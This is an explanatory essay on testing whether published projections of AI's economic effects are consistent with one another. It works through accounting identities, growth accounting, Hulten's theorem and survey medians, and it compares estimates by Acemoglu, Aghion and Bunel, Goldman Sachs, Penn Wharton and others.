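# Testing whether projections of AI's economic impact are consistent with one another

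## What it means for projections to be consistent

Banks, consultancies, AI companies and academic economists publish projections of how artificial intelligence will affect the economy. Some cover spending on data centres or the electricity the centres will use. Others cover output, jobs, or the division of income between wages and profits. Most of these projections are made separately and answer different questions, but some are linked by definition and others by the capacity of factories and power grids. These links make it possible to check whether a given set of projections could all come true in the same economy.

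In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 workers each earn $60,000 a year and together produce $100 million of output. Their pay totals $60 million, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 60%. Three forecasters each make a plausible-sounding projection for the next ten years. The first expects output to grow by 40% after inflation. The second expects AI to remove a tenth of the jobs and the remaining workers' pay to rise by 10% after inflation. The third expects the labour share to stay at 60% because it usually moves slowly.

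The three forecasts cannot all come true. Nine hundred workers at $66,000 earn $59.4 million, which is 42.4% of $140 million. To hold the share at 60%, total pay would have to reach $84 million, or about $93,300 per worker, a rise of 56% where the forecaster expected 10%. Any two of the forecasts can hold without the third. Without the output forecast, for example, output would be $99 million, slightly below where it began. A minimal inconsistent set is a group of projections that cannot all hold, but could if any one were removed. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which forecaster is wrong.

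### Three counts of the same output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians can measure it by output, spending or income.

Suppose a cloud company rents computing to an accounting firm for $30 million, and the accounting firm sells $100 million of services to households. The output count adds up each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. That is $30 million for the cloud company, which for simplicity buys nothing, and $70 million for the accounting firm, for a total of $100 million. The computing is an intermediate input, something one firm buys from another and uses up in production, so adding up both firms' full sales would count it twice. The spending count includes only purchases by final buyers, here the households' $100 million. In a whole economy, it is consumption plus investment plus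 government purchases plus exports, minus imports. The income count adds up wages and profits. If the cloud company pays $10 million in wages and keeps $20 million, while the accounting firm pays $50 million and keeps $20 million, then wages of $60 million and profits of $40 million again total $100 million.

The three counts agree because of how accountants define profit and investment. Profit is whatever remains of a firm's receipts after it has paid its suppliers, staff and production taxes, so total income always equals total output. Goods that a firm makes but doesn't sell count as its own investment in inventories, so total spending equals output too. Statistical agencies estimate the counts from different records and never get a perfect match, so the US accounts include a line for the "statistical discrepancy". That discrepancy reflects errors in measuring the past, which can't justify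 a mismatch in a forecast.

Total output, income and spending are equal, so a projection of one is a projection of all three. A projection of $140 million of output therefore includes $140 million of income for somebody and $140 million of spending by somebody. Anyone who fears "Ghost GDP", output that machines produce and nobody earns the money to buy, must first reconcile that fear with this equality.

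### Contradiction, conditional conflict, tension

The equality of the three counts is an accounting identity, an equation true by definition. A resource constraint is a limit on what an economy can produce by a given date with the inputs and capacity it has. For example, a data centre cannot run in 2028 on turbines that nobody can deliver before 2030. A behavioural assumption is a claim about how people or firms respond, and unlike an identity, it can be false. One example is the assumption that a company whose staff work twice as fast will dismiss half of them instead of taking on more work.

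Projections that violate an identity contradict one another, and no evidence can make them all true. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contradictory forecasts from those that are only unusual. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. Each person gave forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then an overall forecast. Since the three scenarios cover every possibility, the overall forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. When an expert's did not, the researchers asked for a revision, and they discarded any answers that still failed. They also flagged people whose forecasts did not move steadily in one direction from slow to rapid progress, but kept those answers. Such forecasts can be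 consistent, since someone might believe that moderate progress is the worst case for jobs.

Projections in a conditional conflict can all hold without violating any definition, but only if some parameter takes a value outside the range that the evidence supports. For example, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, reasoning that it will profitably take over 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour cost on each. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. For both the 4.6% and the 1.5% to be right, the saving per task would have to be 27% × 1.5 ÷ 0.71, or 57%. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists savings of 25% to 40% for studies of this type. Keeping both numbers therefore requires an argument for the 57%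 saving. The alternative is to assume, as Penn Wharton's economists did, that AI affects more of the economy, about 10% of GDP.

Projections can differ widely because of their parameters alone. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same sort of multiplication to 19.9% of tasks, with a productivity effect of 175% extrapolated from experiments, and gets about 20% over the decade. The difference between 0.7% and 20% does not come from an accounting mistake.

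A tension is weaker still, because the two projections look odd side by side but no equation connects them. The economists in the survey gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and even moderate progress includes robo-taxis that can drive anywhere humans can. Yet they expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, against 2.4% recently. The summary of the survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, rightly describes the two findings as seemingly "in tension". AI's capabilities affect GDP only through adoption, and the economists explained their growth forecast by citing slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips. A reader may find that complacent, but the two forecasts don't contradict each other.

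### Consistent does not mean likely

Passing consistency checks is very weak evidence that a set of projections is correct. In Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, forecasters ran four scenarios through one global model. The combined GDP of the G7 countries in 2060 is 8% higher in the best scenario and 4% lower in the worst. The model forces each scenario to be internally consistent, but at most one of them can happen.

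Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, call internal consistency the core strength of their model. In it, AI adds $2 trillion to US output in the long run, eliminates about 20 million jobs and permanently lowers prices by 7% to 8%. They are right that other forecasters estimate growth, jobs and prices in isolation, and a forecast of a large productivity gain is incomplete if it doesn't account for where the displaced wages go. But an incomplete forecast is not necessarily contradictory, because someone can usually supply the missing part. Any single model also produces numbers that are consistent with one another, even if its inputs are absurd.

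The forecasts in the opening example would also be consistent if the labour share fell to 42.4% within ten years, but such a fall might still be unlikely. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid AI progress, the economists expected the share in US non-farm business to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to only 45% by 2050.

### The test in steps

1. List the projections, with the exact wording and date of each.
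2. Put them on one scale.
3. Solve for the quantity that nobody stated.
4. Compare that quantity with evidence.
5. Name the assumption that would close the gap.

The second step required no work in the opening example, because every figure was already annual, adjusted for inflation and about the same place. With published projections, this step takes most of the effort, and most false findings of inconsistency start there.

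Projections can seem inconsistent when their figures are in different years' prices. The survey's forecast of 2.5% annual growth takes US GDP to $43.7 trillion in 2050. Compared with a 2025 economy of roughly $31 trillion, that looks like growth of 1.4% a year. But the $31 trillion is in current dollars, while the $43.7 trillion is in constant dollars. At 2.5% growth, the 2050 figure implies a 2025 GDP of about $23.6 trillion, which is roughly US output that year at 2017 prices.

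Comparing projections also requires distinguishing levels from growth rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), an article by the policy researcher Anton Shenk, compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71% is the gain over a decade. Acemoglu's annual figure is 0.07 points, so the ratio is about 250. The title's gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars must also be a sum over many years, because even ten years of growth at 30%, the highest estimate in the article, would take a $31 trillion economy only to about $430 trillion.

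Projections also differ in kind. A forecast is what somebody expects, while a scenario describes one possible future without claiming that it is likely. Arguments about data centres often use a third kind, the revenue that AI companies would need to earn for the investment to pay off. If this required revenue exceeds every forecast of actual revenue, no accounting identity is violated, because investors can lose money.

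### One pair converted

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs projected in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. Penn Wharton's figure is also 1.5%, but the two projections do not agree.

Penn Wharton projects that productivity and GDP will be 1.5% higher in 2035 than they would be without AI. Goldman's 1.5% is an annual rate, which compounds to a level effect of about 16% over ten years. Penn Wharton's 1.5% spread over ten years is 0.15 points a year, a tenth of Goldman's rate.

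Goldman's and Penn Wharton's figures differ partly because they measure different things. Goldman's figure is for labour productivity, output per hour of work, which also rises when workers get more equipment. Penn Wharton's method yields total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital accounts for. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP by about 1.5 to estimate labour productivity in the long run, which would raise Penn Wharton's figure to around 2.3%.

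Assuming a later start for Goldman's decade of extra growth cannot reconcile the two projections. That decade starts only after widespread adoption, and Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* left the bank's US forecasts unchanged until at least 2027. If the decade began in the middle of 2034, the extra growth would total about 2.3% by the end of 2035, and the two projections would match for that year. But Penn Wharton also projects a gain of nearly 3% by 2055, perhaps 4.5% after the same adjustment. By then Goldman's decade would have been over for eleven years and delivered its full 16%.

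The amount of work that AI takes over could explain part of the gap between Goldman's and Penn Wharton's projections. Cunningham quotes Goldman's estimate that generative AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work, while Penn Wharton's economists expect it to affect a tenth of GDP. That accounts for a factor of two and a half. The rest has to come from larger savings on each task, or from effects that Penn Wharton leaves out, such as new products. The two projections therefore have a fairly serious conditional conflict.

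### How far apart the growth forecasts are

Cunningham's compilation has fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. Besides those already mentioned, they include estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks; Korinek and Donghyun Suh; and the research organisation Epoch AI. A selection of the estimates, converted to one scale, follows.

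| Estimate | As published | What it measures | Level after ten years, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.71% in ten years | US TFP | +0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 | US productivity and GDP | +1.5% |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | US TFP | +2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 to 1.3 points a year | productivity | +7% to 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | US labour productivity | +16% |
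| BIS | almost 30% after ten years | GDP | just under +30% |
| Korinek and Suh | growth of 18% a year | GDP | +330% |
| Epoch AI | growth of 30% a year | world output | +1,030% |

The last two rows need the most caution. They give total growth, not growth added by AI, so the conversion subtracts an assumed 2% a year, as AI Frontiers also does for its chart. The conversion also assumes that the high rate holds for all ten years. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the economy reaches full automation within twenty years, and growth rises to 18% on the way. Applying that rate from the first year makes the forecast more extreme than the original.

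The projections are also not independent of one another. The BIS economists assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, citing Goldman among others, and then calculated its effect on GDP. Penn Wharton's estimate builds on Acemoglu's framework, as do two European estimates in Cunningham's list.

Compilations also report different figures for the same paper. Cunningham lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.68 to 1.3 points a year, Karger and colleagues list it as 0.5 to 1.3, and Apollo Academy's table for investors, *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), lists it as 0.2 to 0.4. An apparent conflict between projections may therefore come from the summary table rather than the projections themselves.

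In Cunningham's list of growth forecasts, eight of the fourteen entries in the labour share column read "not discussed". Testing most of these forecasts against a wage forecast therefore requires taking the wage forecast from a different author.

### Different worlds

Borrowing an estimate from another projection is risky, because its author may have had a different future in mind. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot world GDP per head under five published futures, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. They say the futures differ largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates cover only models of about GPT-4's generation.

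If so, Acemoglu's 0.7% applies to a world where AI stays limited, while Korinek and Suh's 18% applies to one where machines come to do everything. Both figures can be right for the worlds they assume, but it is a mistake to combine growth from one projection with employment from the other in the same budget.

Differing views of AI progress do not explain every disagreement between projections. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over whether it will arrive. The median economist in their study, told to assume that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050. The scenario behind the 18% figure is similar enough that differing views of AI progress cannot explain most of the gap between the two forecasts.

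### Medians of separate questions

Survey projections can be inconsistent even when the same people answer every question about the same scenario, because the published figures are usually medians and researchers take the median of each question separately. Suppose three people forecast the growth of jobs, of output per worker and of total output, where the last is roughly the sum of the other two. The first answers −3, 6 and 3, the second answers 0, 1 and 1, and the third answers 1, 2 and 3. Each person's forecasts are consistent, but the medians are 0, 2 and 3, which do not add up.

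The survey's forecasts of employment by sector may have a similar problem. Respondents forecast the shares of the labour force in white-collar, blue-collar and service work and the share unemployed. The researchers then calculated "other", mostly public-sector and farm workers, by subtracting the sum of the medians from 100%. For economists in the rapid scenario, "other" drops from 17% in 2025 to 9% in 2050, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they expected it nearly to halve. Any inconsistency among the medians ends up in "other".

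Medians can also combine the answers of groups that disagree. Across all the economists, the median forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress are growth of 3.3% a year by 2030 and 55% of adults working or looking for work by 2050. The 15 economists who expected growth of 5% or more in that scenario put that share at 46.6% in 2050, while the 44 who expected slower growth put it at 58%. The overall medians therefore describe neither group well, and a proper test would check each respondent's answers separately.

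## From time saved on tasks to GDP growth

Many growth projections start from experiments in which people finish a task faster with AI. Converting the time saved into a GDP figure takes two steps, one that follows by definition and one that depends on a model.

The first step is growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources:

growth of output = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital + labour share × growth of labour

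Suppose output and capital each grow by 3% in a year, labour grows by 0.5%, and workers receive 60% of income. Capital then contributes 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points, and labour contributes 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 points. The remaining 1.5 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is defined as this remainder, the equation always balances. Concluding that the extra capital caused 1.2 points of growth requires the behavioural assumption that firms pay for each input according to what it adds to output.

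Higher TFP usually makes investment more attractive, so capital tends to grow too. If capital eventually grows as fast as output while labour stays fixed, output growth equals TFP growth divided by the labour share. With a labour share of two-thirds, this gives the factor of 1.5 that converts TFP growth into long-run labour productivity growth. With the 55.5% labour share in US non-farm business, the factor would be 1.8.

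### Hulten's theorem

The second step links savings on tasks to TFP. A 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten implies that the TFP gain is roughly the affected tasks' share of total costs times the percentage saving on those tasks. For example, if a firm spends $100 to make its product, including $5 on drafting documents, and AI cuts the drafting cost by 20%, the firm can make the same product for $99, a TFP gain of about 1%.

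The firm might also gain by rearranging its work around the cheaper drafting. Hulten's theorem leaves out this gain because a well-run firm has already balanced its spending across tasks, so shifting a few dollars between them gains almost nothing. The theorem applies to small changes in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently, and unlike growth accounting, it can mislead when those conditions aren't met.

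### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

The best-known application is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It multiplies four numbers:

- Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of GDP, according to ratings of what language models could speed up.
- Using AI is profitable for 23% of the exposed tasks. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of installing a system with the wages it would save.
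- AI saves 27% of the labour cost on each of those tasks, the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff.
- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks. AI saves labour here, so the rest of the cost doesn't fall.

Together, the first two factors imply that AI takes over or assists 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Multiplying that share by 27% and then by 53.5% gives a TFP gain of 0.66%, or 0.07 points a year.

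The often-quoted 0.71% comes from the first version of the paper, which put the labour share at 57%. Acemoglu also gave a lower estimate in that version (quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024), under 0.55%, because the experiments cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a model to learn from.

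### The same formula with a result ten times larger

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, sets the two groups of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
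| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap and profitability for a third. The saving on each task, the input that most experiments measure, accounts for only about a sixth. More experiments on how much faster people work with AI would therefore do little to settle this dispute.

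Aghion and Bunel's weakest choice is the 60% figure for exposure. It comes from a study that classified jobs by the abilities they require. Two studies that rated individual tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. The 60% is also a share of tasks, and using it as a share of GDP assumes that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. Changing only this figure, to 19.9%, lowers the gain to 0.23 percentage points a year.

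Aghion and Bunel make a better case on profitability. The 23% is the share of exposed computer vision tasks for which AI was profitable at the costs of the time, and Acemoglu's estimate holds it constant for a decade. They cite evidence that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, AI would become profitable for about half of these tasks within ten years. At 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

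The 40% saving averages three experiments: 55.8% for programmers, 40% for analysts, and about 25% for customer service staff once they had used the tool for a few months. Acemoglu left out the programmers because their experiment covered too narrow a task. A 40% increase in output per hour saves only 29% of the labour cost, because the same work takes 1 ÷ 1.4 of the time. If all three results measure output per hour, Aghion and Bunel's estimate falls to 0.49 points a year.

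Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with the lowest value for every input and 1.24 with the highest. Their second method uses no task data and instead compares AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year when Europe electrified its factories, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, so AI might have a similar effect. The range of 0.68 to 1.3 points in Cunningham's list therefore has a TFP estimate at the low end and an analogy based on labour productivity at the high end.

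### Later evidence on the inputs

Exposure has probably risen since researchers rated it in 2023, because models can now do longer and harder work. But ratings of what AI could do are a poor guide to what firms will use it for. Surveys of use avoid that problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expect that share to be 10.1% in 2030 and 40% in 2050.

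The share of assisted hours is roughly comparable to the product of the first two inputs, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. Interpolating linearly between the economists' two forecasts gives a share of 16% in 2034. That implies a TFP gain over the decade of 2.3% with Acemoglu's other inputs and 3.6% with Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low, since use may have reached that level around the start of his decade. But AI assistance doesn't always save a quarter of the time, so the higher figures may overstate the gain.

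There is less evidence on profitability. In three scenarios written for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Korinek and colleagues assume that the comparable share reaches 20%, 40% or 60% by 2030.

Records of how people use AI are evidence of how much time it saves. adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which is based on how people use Claude. Conversations with a chatbot are a biased sample because people bring it the tasks it handles well. adhikars11 also points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for client meetings and court dates.

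### Goldman Sachs and the OECD on the same scale

Dividing Goldman's 1.5 points of labour productivity growth by 1.5 gives TFP growth of about 1 point a year. This is 50% higher than Aghion and Bunel's main estimate and about fifteen times Acemoglu's.

In *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, Cunningham (2025) also quotes Goldman's projection that generative AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with the gain of about 16% that Goldman's rate implies for the United States. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output, so its gain would add about 4% to world GDP. For the world total to be 7%, the rest of the world would have to gain only about 4%. That is possible if poorer countries have less office work to automate or adopt AI later, but anyone who quotes both figures should state that assumption.

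A 2024 paper by OECD economists gave a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. A later version gives 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Karger and colleagues cite a third OECD range, 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth, for countries with high exposure to AI. Multiplying the second range by 1.5 to convert it from TFP to labour productivity gives 0.45 to 1.35, which almost exactly matches the third.

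The OECD's method starts from Acemoglu's formula and then models how sectors interact. If AI makes some sectors much more productive while haircuts and nursing take as long as before, services like these make up a growing share of spending and slow average productivity growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

### When the formula fails

The slow-sector problem is an example of a more general weakness in Hulten's formula. The formula uses each task's share of costs before the change, but a large saving changes those shares. How they change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms and buyers switch to whatever becomes cheaper. When it is below one, a task that becomes cheaper gets a smaller share of spending, and each further improvement in that task adds less to GDP.

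Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out the terms that Hulten's approximation omits. These terms depend on elasticities of substitution, the network of firms that supply one another, and returns to scale.

In Aghion and Bunel's baseline, AI affects 60% × 50% × 57%, or about 17%, of the economy's costs. The table shows how much total output would rise for different savings on that 17%, if all the workers and machines that AI frees move to other tasks.

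| Saving on the affected tasks | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 90% | 18% | 28% | 48% |
| 99% | 20% | 40% | 120% |
| 100% | 21% | 46% | no limit |

The last column is equivalent to applying Hulten's formula repeatedly with the original shares. At a saving of 40%, the choice of elasticity hardly matters, so this objection weakens Aghion and Bunel's estimate only a little, and Acemoglu's even less. The elasticity matters a great deal for forecasts in which AI does the work almost for free.

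In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output, even if output of the others is unlimited. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that humans must still decide "what matrix to invert". According to notes on Jones and Tonetti's talk at Princeton (2026), infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%.

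Jones and Tonetti also explain the source of the gains differently from the task formula. If machines improve gradually, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the TFP growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened.

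On this account, a ten-year estimate like Acemoglu's misses most of the eventual benefit of automation, which arrives after a long delay. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until the model produces infinite income around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a 4% gain in output by 2040 from the same paper, which is about 0.3 points a year.

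These results are fragile. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and they measured which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". In both calibrations, weak links also slow growth only while some remain, so people who expect AI and robots to take over nearly every task could accept the model and still forecast explosive growth. The disagreement is then about how many tasks will remain unautomated, and for how long. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but predicts only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term.

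The formula also leaves out new products, such as drugs or materials, because it counts only savings on work that people already do. Aghion and Bunel make this point about their own estimate. They argue that automating existing tasks raises growth only until every firm has adopted AI, whereas automating research could raise the growth rate permanently. They add that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, though somebody still has to test them. But they also warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out the newer firms that would spread the gains. Hulten's theorem leaves out that loss because it assumes an efficient economy.

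### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists directly about large gains. They contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts and paid participants $100 an hour. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 43 study growth and technology, 24 study AI, and two came from a list of especially well-known economists.

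In the "rapid" scenario, by the end of 2030 no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and AI agents can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can clean any home in the world and fix its plumbing. AI must do all this as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's pay. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how widely firms would adopt it. On average, the economists gave the scenario a 14% chance.

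The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The growth rates are annual averages over the five years before the date shown, and the other rows give the level at that date.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
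| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 45% |

The working paper's text gives 59.3% for participation in 2030, which was the median before the researchers removed incoherent answers. Weighting changed the forecasts more than that correction did. Europeans and junior economists made up a larger share of the sample than of the people invited, so the researchers gave other respondents more weight. This lowered the 2050 forecasts for the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for participation.

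The rapid scenario adds about a percentage point to today's TFP growth by 2030. Goldman's estimate implies roughly the same gain from generative AI alone, although AI in the rapid scenario can do far more. The economists therefore expect either very slow adoption or many bottlenecks in production.

### Solving for capital

The survey had no question about capital, but the growth-accounting equation supplies the answer. Labour comes first. Participation of 62.6% with 4% unemployment means that 60.1% of adults had jobs in 2025. In the rapid scenario the figure for 2030 is 59.1% × 0.94, or 55.6%, a fall of about 1.6% a year. If the adult population grows by 0.5% a year and hours per worker stay the same, total hours fall by 1.1% a year. The average labour share over the five years is about 54%, which leaves 46% for capital. Therefore:

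3.3 = 2.0 + 0.46 × growth of capital − 0.54 × 1.1

Capital has to grow by 4.1% a year, compared with about 3% in the same calculation for the overall forecast. A country's capital stock is worth roughly three times its annual GDP, so an extra percentage point of capital growth would cost about 3% of GDP, or $900 billion a year. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $448 billion in 2025. An increase in investment of twice that amount is large but not absurd for a world with capable robots.

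Capital probably has to grow by more than 4.1% a year, because the TFP forecast covers only private non-farm business, which produces about three-quarters of GDP. If TFP doesn't grow in the rest of the economy, TFP growth adds 1.5 points to GDP growth instead of 2.0, and capital has to grow by 5.2% a year.

Calculating from output per hour leads to a very different result. In non-farm business, growth in output per hour equals TFP growth plus the capital share times the growth of capital per hour. With the survey's medians, capital per hour grows by (3.2 − 2.0) ÷ 0.46, or 2.6% a year. Hours fall by 1.1% a year, so capital grows by only 1.5%.

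The two results differ because the medians conflict. Output is by definition hours times output per hour, so if hours fall by 1.1% a year and output per hour rises by 3.2%, output grows by 2.1%, well short of the 3.3% forecast. The quarter of GDP outside non-farm business could make up the difference only if its output per hour grew by about 8% a year, which is hardly believable because it is largely government, non-profit organisations and housing. Making up the difference by changing the unemployment forecast would require unemployment to fall almost to zero.

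The forecasts for GDP, output per hour and participation therefore conflict unless the adult population grows by 1.7% a year, which would take very high immigration, or the average worker's hours rise by about 6% in five years. Dropping any one of the three forecasts also removes the conflict. The overall forecasts have a similar but smaller gap of about 0.7 points. Respondents probably started from the recent trend on each chart and didn't lower their GDP forecasts to account for the shrinking workforce. None of the researchers' seven coherence checks compared GDP with hours and output per hour.

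The forecasts for 2050 are more consistent with one another. Between 2030 and 2050, participation falls by about 0.4% a year, so employment stays flat if the adult population grows by the same percentage. Output per hour in non-farm business rises by 4.0% a year, and GDP can grow by 3.5% if growth in the rest of the economy is 2%. Capital then grows by 1.9% a year, or by 3.0% after adjusting for the narrower coverage of TFP.

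Both rates are below the growth of output, which is odd if machines take over much of the work and the capital share rises from 48% to 55%. If capital grew by 3.0% a year from 2030 to 2050, each unit would earn over a quarter more by the end of that period. Such returns would normally attract more investment, so the forecasts make sense only if something holds investment back, such as scarce savings or long construction delays.

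## Output, wages, employment and labour's share of income

Growth accounting explains where extra output comes from but leaves open who receives the income. A second identity links output to pay. By definition, total pay equals output times the labour share. Dividing both sides by the number of workers gives:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

Any two of output per worker, the average wage and the labour share determine the third. In the opening example of three forecasts, output per worker rose by 56% and the average wage by 10%, so the labour share had to fall from 60% to 60% × 1.10 ÷ 1.56, or about 42%. The growth rate of the average wage equals the growth rate of output per worker minus the rate at which the labour share shrinks.

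The identity can be used to derive a wage forecast from Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. In the rapid scenario, output per hour in US non-farm business grows by 3.2% a year until 2030, while the labour share falls from 55.5% to 52%, or by 1.3% a year. Hourly pay therefore grows by 1.9% a year. The same calculation for the overall forecast gives 1.6%. Both results are rough because they combine medians of separate questions. Even so, a difference of 0.3 percentage points is small for a scenario in which AI can run a company.

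Pay in this identity includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. It is an average, so a few very large salaries can raise it. It is also adjusted for the prices of everything the economy produces, including things workers don't buy, such as data centres. If the prices of what workers do buy, such as food and housing, rise faster than prices overall, their living standards rise more slowly than this measure of pay.

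### Slogans that cannot all hold

Three popular claims about AI cannot all be true: that it will make workers far more productive, that their pay will stagnate, and that the labour share will barely move.

Another common set of projections combines the loss of a fifth of jobs to AI within five years with GDP growth of 2% a year and ordinary productivity growth. Losing a fifth of jobs over five years shrinks employment by 4.4% a year, so for GDP to grow by 2%, output per worker would have to grow by 6.7% a year, more than three times its recent rate. If productivity growth stayed at 1.9%, GDP would be 12% lower after five years, which would be a depression.

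Very fast growth makes it hard for workers as a group to become poorer. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth of 30% a year or more. Five years at that rate would multiply output by 3.7, so total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped from 60% to below 16%. At 10% a year, the share would have to drop below 37%.

### The Anthropic Institute's model, step by step

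*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that calculates output, wages, employment and the labour share together. Anthropic's in-house institute published the paper in September 2026. The model covers the United States until the start of 2030 and has three scenarios, to which the economists assign no probabilities.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
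|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own field | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's work in which AI plays a part. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all work and people use it for 60% of that half, so the share is 30%. The model's starting point for mid-2026 is 14% × 10%, or 1.4%. All the affected work is in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers.

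The productivity gain per task determines the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). A 123% rise in a task's productivity cuts its cost by 55%. By Hulten's theorem, TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 14%, where 0.80 is the 123% gain in logarithms (ln 2.23). The model's more exact figure is 13.4%.

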